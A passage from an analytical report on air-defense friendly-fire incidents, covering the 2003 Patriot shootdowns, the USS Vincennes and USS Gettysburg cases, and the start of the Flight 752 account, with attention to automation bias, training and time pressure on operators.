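Central Command gave a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which also labeled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command post ordered two launches.

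The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organization, gave a third description in 2019. It found that the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", as quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

These accounts differ on whether the track was a mislabeled jet or a phantom, and on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's own 2007 review describes the F/A-18 as misclassified and doesn't mention a phantom. In all of them, the displays showed a ballistic missile and no one challenged the system's label. In both Hawley's version and Central Command's, the decisive order came from the command post. Neither version states how many seconds were available or whether the jet's IFF was working. If Hawley is right about the phantom, a working transponder might not have helped, because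 there was no aircraft at the position the operators were assessing.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

### Why 2 in 11 is not the error rate

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were the fratricides, so 18 percent of engagements hit friendly aircraft. That figure is a good measure of how far to trust a decision to fire, but not of how likely a battery was to fire at a friendly aircraft it was tracking.

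Calculating that chance requires knowing how many friendly aircraft the batteries tracked. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, notes that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot batteries, so possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. Multiplying the two numbers gives 2.46 million, which is an upper limit because no battery could have observed every flight.

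| What is counted | Fratricides | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All US Patriot engagements | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Engagements of supposed ballistic missiles | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Engagements of supposed anti-radiation missiles | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Coalition sorties | 2 of 41,000 | 0.005% |
| Every possible pairing of a battery and a sortie | 2 of 2.46 million | 0.00008% |

The rates differ so much because nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. If the coalition had flown only 410 sorties at the same risk per sortie, the expected number of fratricides would have been 0.02 instead of 2, and almost every engagement would have been correct. Patriot's largely automatic operation was meant for heavy missile attacks, in which a "missile" label is much more likely to be right.

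The second and third rows cover very few cases, but they suggest that crews should not have trusted the two labels equally. In the model of waiting and firing, p is the chance that a contact is hostile. Across all 11 engagements p is 0.82, close to the 0.8 used to illustrate the model. It may have been far lower for a contact over Kuwait labelled an anti-radiation missile.

Patriot crews did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land, a Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). Crews could let a real missile through when nothing they protected was in its path. This is the model's option of holding fire, and crews could take it because the stakes were low, not because they had extra time. It would be more useful to know how many friendly aircraft were briefly labeled as missiles but had the label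 removed before anyone fired.

### Would a remotely operated battery have waited?

The 2003 investigations did not test whether removing the crew from danger would have slowed the decision to fire, so any answer is an inference. The Tornado shootdown is the better candidate for a case where it would have. The crew fired to save themselves from what they thought was a missile heading for the battery, and the British board thought the aircraft would probably have been reclassified if they had waited. A crew operating the battery from a safe distance could have risked losing a radar and waited.

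The model shows how much this could matter. Here p is still 0.8 and the cost of hitting a friend is still 1, while q, the chance that waiting reveals a friend, is set at 0.6 to reflect the board's "probably". The benefit of waiting is then 0.12. If the crew and equipment together are worth 0.7, waiting is the better choice only when the chance of being hit in the meantime is below 21 percent. If the equipment alone is worth 0.2, the threshold rises to 75 percent.

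But this battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missiles, and losing its radar could have exposed them. Adding 1 for that danger makes the thresholds about 9 percent with a crew and 12.5 percent without one. The case for waiting then depends much more on whether another battery could cover the troops than on where the operators sat.

Operating this battery remotely would also have required the communications equipment it lacked. If that equipment had arrived, a wider view of the airspace might have saved the Tornado even with the crew on site. A remote crew with the same training and rules might still have fired early to protect an expensive radar.

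The F/A-18 shootdown is a much weaker candidate. The supposed ballistic missile threatened a unit in the field, which would have been in the same danger whether or not the battery had a crew. In Central Command's version, the missile appeared to be heading for the second battery and its neighbors, but the order to launch came from the command post. The person who gave the order was therefore probably not in immediate danger, and being at a distance did not make them wait. Removing the second battery's crew might still have reduced the urgency somewhat. In Hawley's version, the launch was unintended, so fear for anyone's safety had little to do with it.

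Brookings reports a proposal by CNA's Larry Lewis to put more of the risk on machines, so that they can use tactical patience or move closer to identify a threat. It presents the proposal as a response to both shootdowns, which it describes as self-defense. That description fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one. Moving closer is also of little use to a ground-based radar tracking a jet.

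The crews' fear of attack was reasonable. In a third incident, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

### Explanations for the mistakes

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain the shootdowns. Vane described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley traced the problem back decades, to developers who automated what they could and left operators to deal with whatever the system could not handle, though nobody had properly established whether people could do that.

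Tests then showed that Patriot sometimes mislabeled tracks, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect these warnings. The Army taught routines through "rote drills" and put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. By the time the war started, automation bias was to be expected. Hawley puts little blame on the crews, who did what the Army had taught them.

Hawley had predicted such accidents in 1992, so this explanation also vindicates him, but others reached similar conclusions. Hawley reports that the Army's board objected to giving such a lethal system to crews with so little training, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator control. The British board described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but added that their training had concentrated on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. Meeting the training standard therefore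 had not prepared them for this situation.

Misplaced trust explains more about the shootdowns than boredom does, because each crew noticed the contact on the display, believed the label and acted. Long monitoring may still have contributed by leaving operators without a clear idea of what else was in the sky, so that they had to work it out in a hurry.

Even a skeptical crew would have had little to go on in the Tornado case, because it would have seen the same symbol and the same silent IFF, with no data link to check them against. The Defense Science Board listed Mode 4 first among the shortfalls and was "puzzled" that poor results in training exercises had never led to a proper fix. The missing communications were also part of a wider problem. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal paper, lists long-distance communications equipment as a major shortfall in Patriot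 brigades. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes another Army review, which found jammed communications and "atrophied" air defense skills.

Better communication links would not necessarily have saved the F/A-18. In Central Command's account, the batteries and command post were in contact, and the mistake spread through their communications. Agreement between two radars is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same error. If interference affected both, the second report increased confidence while adding very little information.

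That case points instead to problems with command and knowledge of the system. The tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The Army's internal paper found that soldiers generally knew little about Patriot's initial settings and how these affected a battle. It also found that crews at Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not told each other about anomalies, so a crew could encounter a fault without knowing that another site had already seen it.

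More than one explanation can be correct. The British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado's destruction and that a delay in firing probably would have too, so fixing either the transponder or the firing doctrine might have been enough. Hawley's account is most useful for explaining why the people in the system did not catch errors that started elsewhere.

### What the Army changed

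The Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, made the quickest change. After the F/A-18 shootdown, it barred them from firing, even in self-defense, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved the engagement. Patriot units launched no more missiles in that phase of the war. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such approval, so the rule prevented fratricide largely by giving up protection against them. No one was harmed as a result, because no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

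By December 2004 the U.S. Army had begun adding satellite radio to battalion command posts and improving the software that classifies and matches tracks. It also replaced the improvised use of standby. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting, Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly approve each engagement. If the crew has selected it, this setting should prevent an order to get ready from becoming an order to fire.

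Tests of the next major software version were less encouraging. The Army combined it with a new battalion control center, similar in concept to the one on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, because it no longer thought that two people in a van should run an engagement. In a 2006 trial, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of operators than the training standard provided. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester, Michael Gilmore, reached a similar conclusion about a later test, according to Hawley's 2011 article. The tests show that the same kinds of mistake persisted after the first round of fixes, but not how often crews would make them in war, because such tests include deliberately difficult situations.

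Training improved. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong. Trainees now practiced situations like those of 2003 and learned to question the software's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. Units had bought extra training equipment without adopting the teaching method that Hawley's team considered more important. As of 2017, similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. In a separate paper for the Army's research institute, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues describe supervisory control, the work of monitoring an automated system and stepping in, as "largely unaddressed" in air and missile defense.

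The clearest change in the rules concerns the operating modes. Brookings reports that by about 2020 the Army's manual allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". Crews could engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in either mode, and typically chose automatic. The rule protects a friendly jet that the software recognizes as an aircraft. But in 2003 the software had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and the operators who destroyed the F/A-18 believed they were facing a ballistic missile. The newer rule would still have allowed automatic fire in both cases.

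## Two warship shootdowns: Vincennes in 1988 and Gettysburg in 2024

The US Navy has traditionally trusted its air defense crews more, and its software less, than the Army did with Patriot before 2003, but its ships have made the same kind of mistake. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on its way to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both ships used the Aegis combat system. In both cases, the crew believed their ship or group was under attack, and the captain decided to fire.

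The evidence from the Vincennes case is also unusually good because the ship's computers recorded its radar tracks and many of the buttons that operators pressed. Investigators could therefore compare what the system showed with what the crew remembered.

### What Aegis does and what its crew decides

Aegis connects a warship's radar, displays and missiles. The radar follows many aircraft at once, and the computers maintain the tracks, send IFF queries, exchange data with other ships and guide interceptors. A crew can also switch on preset rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, to let software take over further steps. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe the options:

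| Step | Rules off | Rules on |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a track | A sailor weighs its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions | Software sends the IFF query and assigns a label |
| Choose a target | The crew decides | Software picks out threats and prompts the crew to engage |
| Fire | The crew fires | Software fires at contacts that meet set criteria unless a person stops it |

People made the important decisions aboard Vincennes. The ship's software queried nearby aircraft by IFF once a minute, but its rule for labeling fast contacts as assumed enemies applied only above 1,150 knots, about three times the airliner's speed. A sailor identified the contact, officers advised the captain, and the captain turned a firing key.

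### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His findings appear with his superiors' comments in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

Iranian gunboats had fired toward Vincennes's helicopter that morning. Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, closed in on the boats and opened fire at 10:13 a.m. Iranian time. Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the fight. Four minutes after the ships opened fire, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its route took it toward the two ships.

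The Vincennes crew had reasons to be suspicious. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the July 4 weekend. Ships also had local instructions to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events |
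|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the airliner |
| 10:19 | 40 | About 4,000 | Vincennes sends its first warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | A sailor reports a possible F-14, and one of the ship's two main guns jams |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | Vincennes tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 | About 10,000 | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
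| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Another frigate, USS Sides, sends a last warning on the civilian frequency |
| 10:24:05 | 12 | About 12,400 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles launches |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit |

The F-14 report came from a misread IFF display, which briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner's transponder sent the same civilian code throughout. The sailor using the display had left the query pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it, and a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered. Another sailor checked the published flight schedule and found no match, partly because of the flight's delay and a time-zone difference, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. One officer suggested to Rogers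 that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment.

The airliner's failure to answer radio warnings, which also seemed to count against it, was about as weak a sign of hostility as a missing IFF reply. Fogarty's timeline lists five warnings on a military distress frequency, which commercial aircraft would not answer, according to the fleet's own briefing. Four more went out on the international civilian frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with takeoff and air traffic control to be listening. Those four also did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

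Based on the number of flights alone, an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was at least as likely to be an airliner as a fighter, before anyone looked at its altitude or transponder code. The inquiry lists ten civilian flights leaving the airport that day, though some are legs of the same flight. Over the previous week, there had been about one F-14 patrol a day, plus other military traffic. But Vincennes was in a gunfight, and Iranian fighters had taken off during a clash with American ships in April.

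### How much time Rogers had

The U.S. Department of Defense report gives several decision times because its contributors measured from different points. About seven minutes passed between detection and the order to fire. Rogers learned of the possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he gave the order. General George Crist, then head of U.S. Central Command, put Rogers's real decision window at less than a minute, counting only the period when the aircraft was approaching ten miles.

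Ten miles mattered because Vincennes's defensive missiles became less reliable inside that distance, while an Iranian aircraft with Maverick missiles could attack from as far as 13 miles. So Rogers fired close to the last useful moment. He had received permission to fire at 20 miles, and an officer had urged him to do so. Although he was in personal danger, he waited more than a minute longer, partly because the aircraft gave off none of the radar signals expected from an attacker.

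Rogers used nearly all of the available time, but spent much of it on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate threat. One gun was jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information center, where the crew followed the battle. Rogers relied on others to check the aircraft, and they did not check the most useful piece of information they had.

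### The reported descent

The tapes show the airliner climbing from takeoff until the missiles hit, but in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, Rogers heard that it was descending. A sailor had started calling out updates whenever the internal voice circuit was free, and by the end was yelling. The officer advising Rogers on air defense passed the reports on. Crist pointed out that this officer could have read the correct altitude on the console in front of him. The officer told the inquiry he'd had "no reason to doubt" the sailors.

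Investigators never fully explained the mistake. Navy medical specialists suggested scenario fulfillment, in which the sailor unconsciously fit the data to an attack he expected. Fogarty also thought the sailor might have called out falling distances that listeners took for altitudes, or mixed up the two on the display.

*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a third explanation, which Navy Captain Kristen Dotterway proposed later. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. Aegis then switched it to 4131, the number Sides was using, and 4474 passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who asked for 4474 would have received that aircraft's data. Fogarty ruled out duplicate tracks under the new number, but his timeline gives this theory some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474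 for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, but it had been flying at about 380. One operator's five-second look doesn't prove that the crew's figure came from 4474.

Senior officers also disagreed about whether the false reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought altitude was unlikely to have settled the question, since an attacker at 13,000 feet could still have dived on the ship. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the system. Rogers's decision at 20 miles supports Crist and Fogarty's view. He delayed firing then because the evidence didn't look like an attack, so an accurate report of a steady climb could well have made him delay again.

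The errors also shaped the first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe described the plane as diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but this turned out to be the altitude of the falling wreckage. Any decision time that rests on a crew's memory alone may therefore be unreliable.

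### The view from USS Sides

USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft but judged it differently. Some of its sailors read the civilian code and took the contact for an airliner on a route that ships' crews called the "Haj" flight. The captain, Commander David Carlson, decided the aircraft was no threat because its path would not bring it dangerously close to Sides, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, there were no hostile radar signals, and earlier flights had been harmless. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

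Comparing Sides with Vincennes is the closest the case comes to comparing people out of danger with people in it, and it appears to support the claim about human risk. But Sides also wasn't fighting gunboats, and its operators had not picked up the false military code. Carlson may have judged better because his ship was safer, his crew was less busy, or their information was better. He also didn't need to be certain that the aircraft was civilian, because his reasons would have applied to an F-14 too.

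The calmer crew of the Sides did not prevent the shootdown. The officer directing the ship's weapons didn't remember hearing his sailors identify the aircraft as an airliner, and Fogarty's timeline lists no message from the Sides disputing the F-14 label. A remote crew with time to think would be no more help if its doubts did not reach the person with the firing key.

### Two missiles from Gettysburg

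In December 2024 Gettysburg was the air defense commander for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which were fighting the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The Navy released its investigation a year later. Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* both quote extensively from the 152-page report.

Truman's aircraft struck Yemen that evening. Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, then failed for about three hours. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships against drones and missiles. The reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. His side had not fully approved the plan for defending the group, and not every unit had received it.

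Link 16 came back more than two hours before the shootdown, but IFF was also faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over in Gettysburg's combat information center as the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. They saw unknown contacts that a working system would have marked as friendly. Some observers aboard thought all the jets had already landed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the group's airborne radar plane was having radar problems. The crew may therefore have had little time to watch the jets approach, though the public accounts don't give a figure.

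At about 11:25 p.m. GMT on December 21 (December 22 in the Red Sea), Gettysburg fired at what its crew had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. The target was an F/A-18 returning from refueling other jets. Its two crew members saw the interceptor turn toward them and ejected. Rescuers recovered both. About a minute later, Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18. Its pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it.

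The carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols where the display had shown a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, the officer overseeing the battle gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people aboard the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to stop. According to Task & Purpose, the investigation also faulted the admiral commanding the group for not preventing the second shot.

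The two launches were so close together that only an almost immediate order could have stopped the second. But the five-minute gap left the third jet at risk. It also weakens the idea that the crew simply acted too hastily, because by then the evidence of friendly fire was strong and the officers needed only to stop.

### Causes from minutes and causes from weeks

Both crews were under real pressure, but many of the causes were older than the engagements.

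| When the problem arose | Vincennes | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|
| In the final minutes | Gunboat fight, jammed gun, false reports of descent | Houthi attack, reduced radar coverage, no cease-fire order |
| Earlier that day | Late flight that did not seem to match the schedule | Link 16 outage, changed flight plan, shift unaware of the IFF fault |
| Weeks or months earlier | Shortened preparation, reorganized air defense team, "assumed enemy" rule | Little time with the carrier group, recurring IFF and Link 16 faults |
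| During design | No clear display of climb or descent | IFF software problem shared by other ships |

Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group whose air defense it commanded. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little training together, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. That summary omits the equipment failures, but the fuller accounts show that these were closely connected to the crew's failures, since people aboard knew about the IFF failures but nobody made sure that those on watch did.

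Vincennes had deployed on short notice and missed two exercises that ships normally completed before going to the Gulf, though Fogarty judged its training adequate. Rogers had weakened the air defense team more specifically by moving his most trusted officer to a new position beside him. This left a less experienced officer, not yet fully qualified, coordinating the ship's air defense, and removed a check on what the operators were reporting. The tapes show that in the final minute the less experienced officer repeatedly pressed buttons in the wrong order while the system prompted him to select a weapon.

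Time pressure better explains why nobody corrected the crews' wrong beliefs than how those beliefs formed. With more time, these weaknesses need not have led to the shootdowns. In ten more minutes, Gettysburg's crew could have asked the carrier which jets were still in the air, and Vincennes's crew could have finished fighting the gunboats. But the wrong beliefs formed before the most pressured moments. Vincennes's crew had already labeled the aircraft an F-14 four minutes before the launch, and Gettysburg's operators had wrongly assumed since coming on watch that IFF and Link 16 were working.

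The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials reached a similar conclusion about the Truman group, judging that all four of its mishaps, including the shootdown, were preventable despite the pressure of combat. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame for failing to assess the risk that had built up across the group.

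Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, while the later investigators called Hodges's decision "neither responsible nor prudent". The verdicts differ partly because Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he received and used, whereas Hodges's investigators considered the "totality of information available" to him, including faults he could have found out about. Rogers would have come out worse by that stricter standard, because consoles a few feet away showed the correct altitude.

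### What the Red Sea figures leave out

A fair test of time pressure would compare mistaken engagements with correct ones. Truman's group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. With the two jets, that makes at least six targets, a third of them friendly. Like Patriot's 2 in 11, that fraction is not the chance that a ship would fire at a friendly aircraft.

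Figures for the wider campaign are less useful. Air Force Times cites a chart in the investigation showing more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces since October 2023. An attempt may involve several weapons, and ships did not necessarily fire at all of them, so dividing one shootdown by 200 would not give an error rate. The published accounts also don't include the total number of correct engagements or decision times for any crew, so it is unclear whether Gettysburg's crew had less time than crews that decided correctly.

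They do show who was in danger. Gettysburg was defending the carrier and the rest of the group as well as itself, so an uncrewed cruiser with the same job would have had nearly the same reason to fire quickly. On Vincennes, Rogers was worried about his own ship, and taking its crew out of danger would have made a longer wait much easier to accept. But he was also responsible for Montgomery, and Fogarty thought this made him feel a stronger duty to act.

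### Patriot and Aegis compared

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to show that two organizations can run similar automation in very different ways. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several sailors share the work of identifying a contact and can identify it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual includes a reminder that IFF equipment may not be working.

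The manual limits that apparent safeguard against what happened in 2003. If time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy, so a skeptical crew would fire at the same silent aircraft as a trusting one.

The study presents Vincennes as the reverse of the Patriot cases, claiming that the crew disregarded a system that had correctly identified a civilian aircraft. This overstates what Aegis did. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. It recorded the aircraft's climb and civilian IFF code, but the crew had to interpret them. They first labeled the aircraft an F-14 because a sailor trusted one instrument reading too much, and they overlooked several better readings.

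The Gettysburg crew's mistake, a month after the study appeared, is easier to recognize as automation bias. The crew expected IFF and Link 16 to mark friendly aircraft, so they took the lack of a mark as a sign that an aircraft wasn't friendly. The Navy's preference for human decisions offered little protection because the crew still depended on automated systems to identify friendly aircraft. This evidence doesn't show which service's approach is safer, because that would require error rates for both in comparable airspace.

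### Whether the software was to blame

*Machine Failing* argues that accidents like these begin much earlier, in how the US military buys software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials write the requirements, a contractor builds to them, and operators test the software late, when major changes are expensive. The article contrasts this explanation with two older ones. Normal accident theory holds that complex systems with closely linked parts will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. Research on high-reliability organizations holds that good training and culture can prevent most accidents.

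Its best evidence on Vincennes comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis. Jaffe had served on warships in Vietnam, and in the 1970s he argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so operators in the middle of a battle had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. Jaffe recalled that the Navy would review the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

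The official inquiry supports him on the display. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended considering a way to mark contacts as "ascending" or "descending". A government audit published three weeks after the shootdown, using interviews from before it, also found serious limits in how the Navy tested Aegis. Crews could often guess when and from where a test attack would come.

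A better display might have prevented the false reports of descent, but it would not have corrected the F-14 label, ended the gunfight or made the airliner's pilot answer. Anyone who looked twice at the existing consoles could also see the altitude rising, so the design made the error easier to make but not inevitable. Some of the article's claims are also hard to disprove. It treats the reassigned track number as a risk designers should have anticipated, but after an accident one can say that about almost any unexpected interaction.

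The Gettysburg shootdown is a useful test of the theory because the article did not draw on it. The theory predicts that known software problems will go unfixed until they cause harm. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board", not confined to cruisers, and the Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis, which fits the theory well. But more than 30 Navy warships took part in the fighting in the region, so a shared problem cannot by itself explain why Gettysburg was the one that shot down a jet. Its crew had also barely worked with the carrier's, and the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was failing. Even without a software fix, telling the new shift about the fault might have been enough to save the jet.

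## Mistaken shootdowns during missile and drone attacks, 2020 to 2026

When Gettysburg fired at its own side's jets, its crew were expecting Houthi drones and cruise missiles, which can be launched without risking a pilot. Most arguments about whether uncrewed systems make forces more patient concern the force that owns them. But uncrewed weapons may also leave the other side less time to decide, because its crews have to identify every contact while an attack is under way or seems likely. In five other incidents between 2020 and 2026, forces in that position mistakenly targeted two airliners, four American fighter jets and an American drone.

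### How a drone attack uses up a defender's time

A single drone usually gives a defender more time than a missile because it is slower. In the earlier timeline, a missile flying at 300 meters per second and detected at 30 kilometers left 60 seconds to decide. A propeller-driven attack drone might fly at 50 meters per second, which would leave 477 seconds, or about eight minutes, with the other assumptions unchanged. Even if the radar detects the drone only at 10 kilometers, because it is small and flies low, 77 seconds remain.

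Operators have less time to decide on each contact when many drones arrive at once. An attacker who risks no pilots can send large numbers, including decoys, and if twenty arrive together, one operator has about 24 seconds for each. Adding a few fast missiles makes this worse. An operator who takes contacts in the order they appear and spends 24 seconds on each reaches the fourth after 72 seconds. If the fourth is a missile, the deadline for deciding passed 12 seconds earlier. A well-trained crew would deal with the fastest contacts first, but those also include friendly jets.

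Radar often can't distinguish friendly or civilian aircraft from attacking missiles and drones by speed. Many cruise missiles fly about as fast as an airliner, and large surveillance drones fly about as fast as a light aircraft. A fighter descending toward its carrier can resemble a missile attacking the ship. Both sides may also be flying similar drones.

An attack also changes what defenders expect to see. Suppose 20 hostile drones and 5 friendly aircraft are in range. A contact chosen at random then has an 80 percent chance of being hostile, which is the value of p in the model of waiting and firing. Ten minutes later, the defenders may have destroyed all the drones, leaving only friendly aircraft. A crew that still believes p is 0.8 may fire at one of these aircraft even when there is plenty of time to wait.

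A drone attack could cause mistakes by leaving defenders less time to assess each contact or by making them too ready to see an enemy. More time helps with the first problem, but it helps with the second only if defenders use it to get new information.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On January 3, 2020, a US drone strike near Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior general in Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Iran retaliated at about 2 a.m. on January 8 by firing some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected the United States to strike back and moved mobile air defense units into position around Tehran. Shortly after 6:14 a.m., one of these units, a short-range Tor-M1, fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from the city's international airport. All 176 people aboard died.

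Iran denied responsibility for three days. Its accident investigators later published a detailed account, but they treated the military's conduct as outside their remit. In Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a government team checked that account against public evidence and classified intelligence. Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations, so it had an interest in showing that the blame went beyond one operator. However, the team found no reason to doubt the times in Iran's reports, and those times are the most useful evidence of how quickly the operator acted.

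| Tehran time | Event | Seconds after classification |
|---|---|---|
| 06:12 | The airliner takes off | |
| 06:13:56 | The operator classifies it as a threat | 0 |
| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report it to the coordination center | 23 |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile | 43 |
| 06:14:56 | The cockpit recorder picks up a sound like a detonation | 60 |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires the second missile | 73 |

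Three days after the shootdown, Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had "10 seconds to decide". According to the timeline, the operator fired 43 seconds after classifying the contact and 20 seconds after the attempted call. Hajizadeh may have meant the time the operator thought he had, which would have affected how he acted. The time available can't be calculated, because no missile was coming, but 43 seconds is the better figure for the time he used.

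Many air defense crews fire two missiles in quick succession and then check the result, but this operator appears to have fired the second only after seeing that the first had not brought down the target. He therefore had another 30 seconds to call again or stop.

#### The misaligned launcher

A mobile launcher must be aligned with north before its radar can show where a contact is coming from. Iran's investigators concluded that the crew had failed to realign the launcher after a move. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) gives the error as 107 degrees, from an Iranian report of July 2020, and the final report gives it as 105. The airliner was flying northwest on a heading of 309 degrees, but the battery read this as 56 degrees, according to World of Aviation. Those headings match the 107-degree figure (309 + 107 − 360 = 56). A jet climbing away from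 Tehran's airport therefore appeared to be coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

The Canadian team thought such an error likely and consistent with the Tor's technical specifications, but argued that it should not have been enough to bring down an airliner, because it would have affected every other aircraft the battery tracked. Nine flights had left the airport that morning before Flight 752, four of them after 4:54 a.m., when Iran says the unit moved. If the operator had asked his superiors about any of these four, they could have noticed that an airliner on a known route was appearing in the wrong part of the sky.

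Iran says the battery was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, so it would not have detected the earlier flights. The Canadians considered this unlikely for a unit on high alert. Their view is more plausible, but they inferred it from normal military practice and had no access to the battery's logs.

The airliner's steady climb was probably another clue that it was not a cruise missile, which normally approaches low. The misalignment rotated the operator's whole picture, so it would have changed a contact's apparent direction but not its altitude. Iran Air Flight 655 had also been climbing steadily when Vincennes fired at it in 1988.

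#### The call that did not arrive

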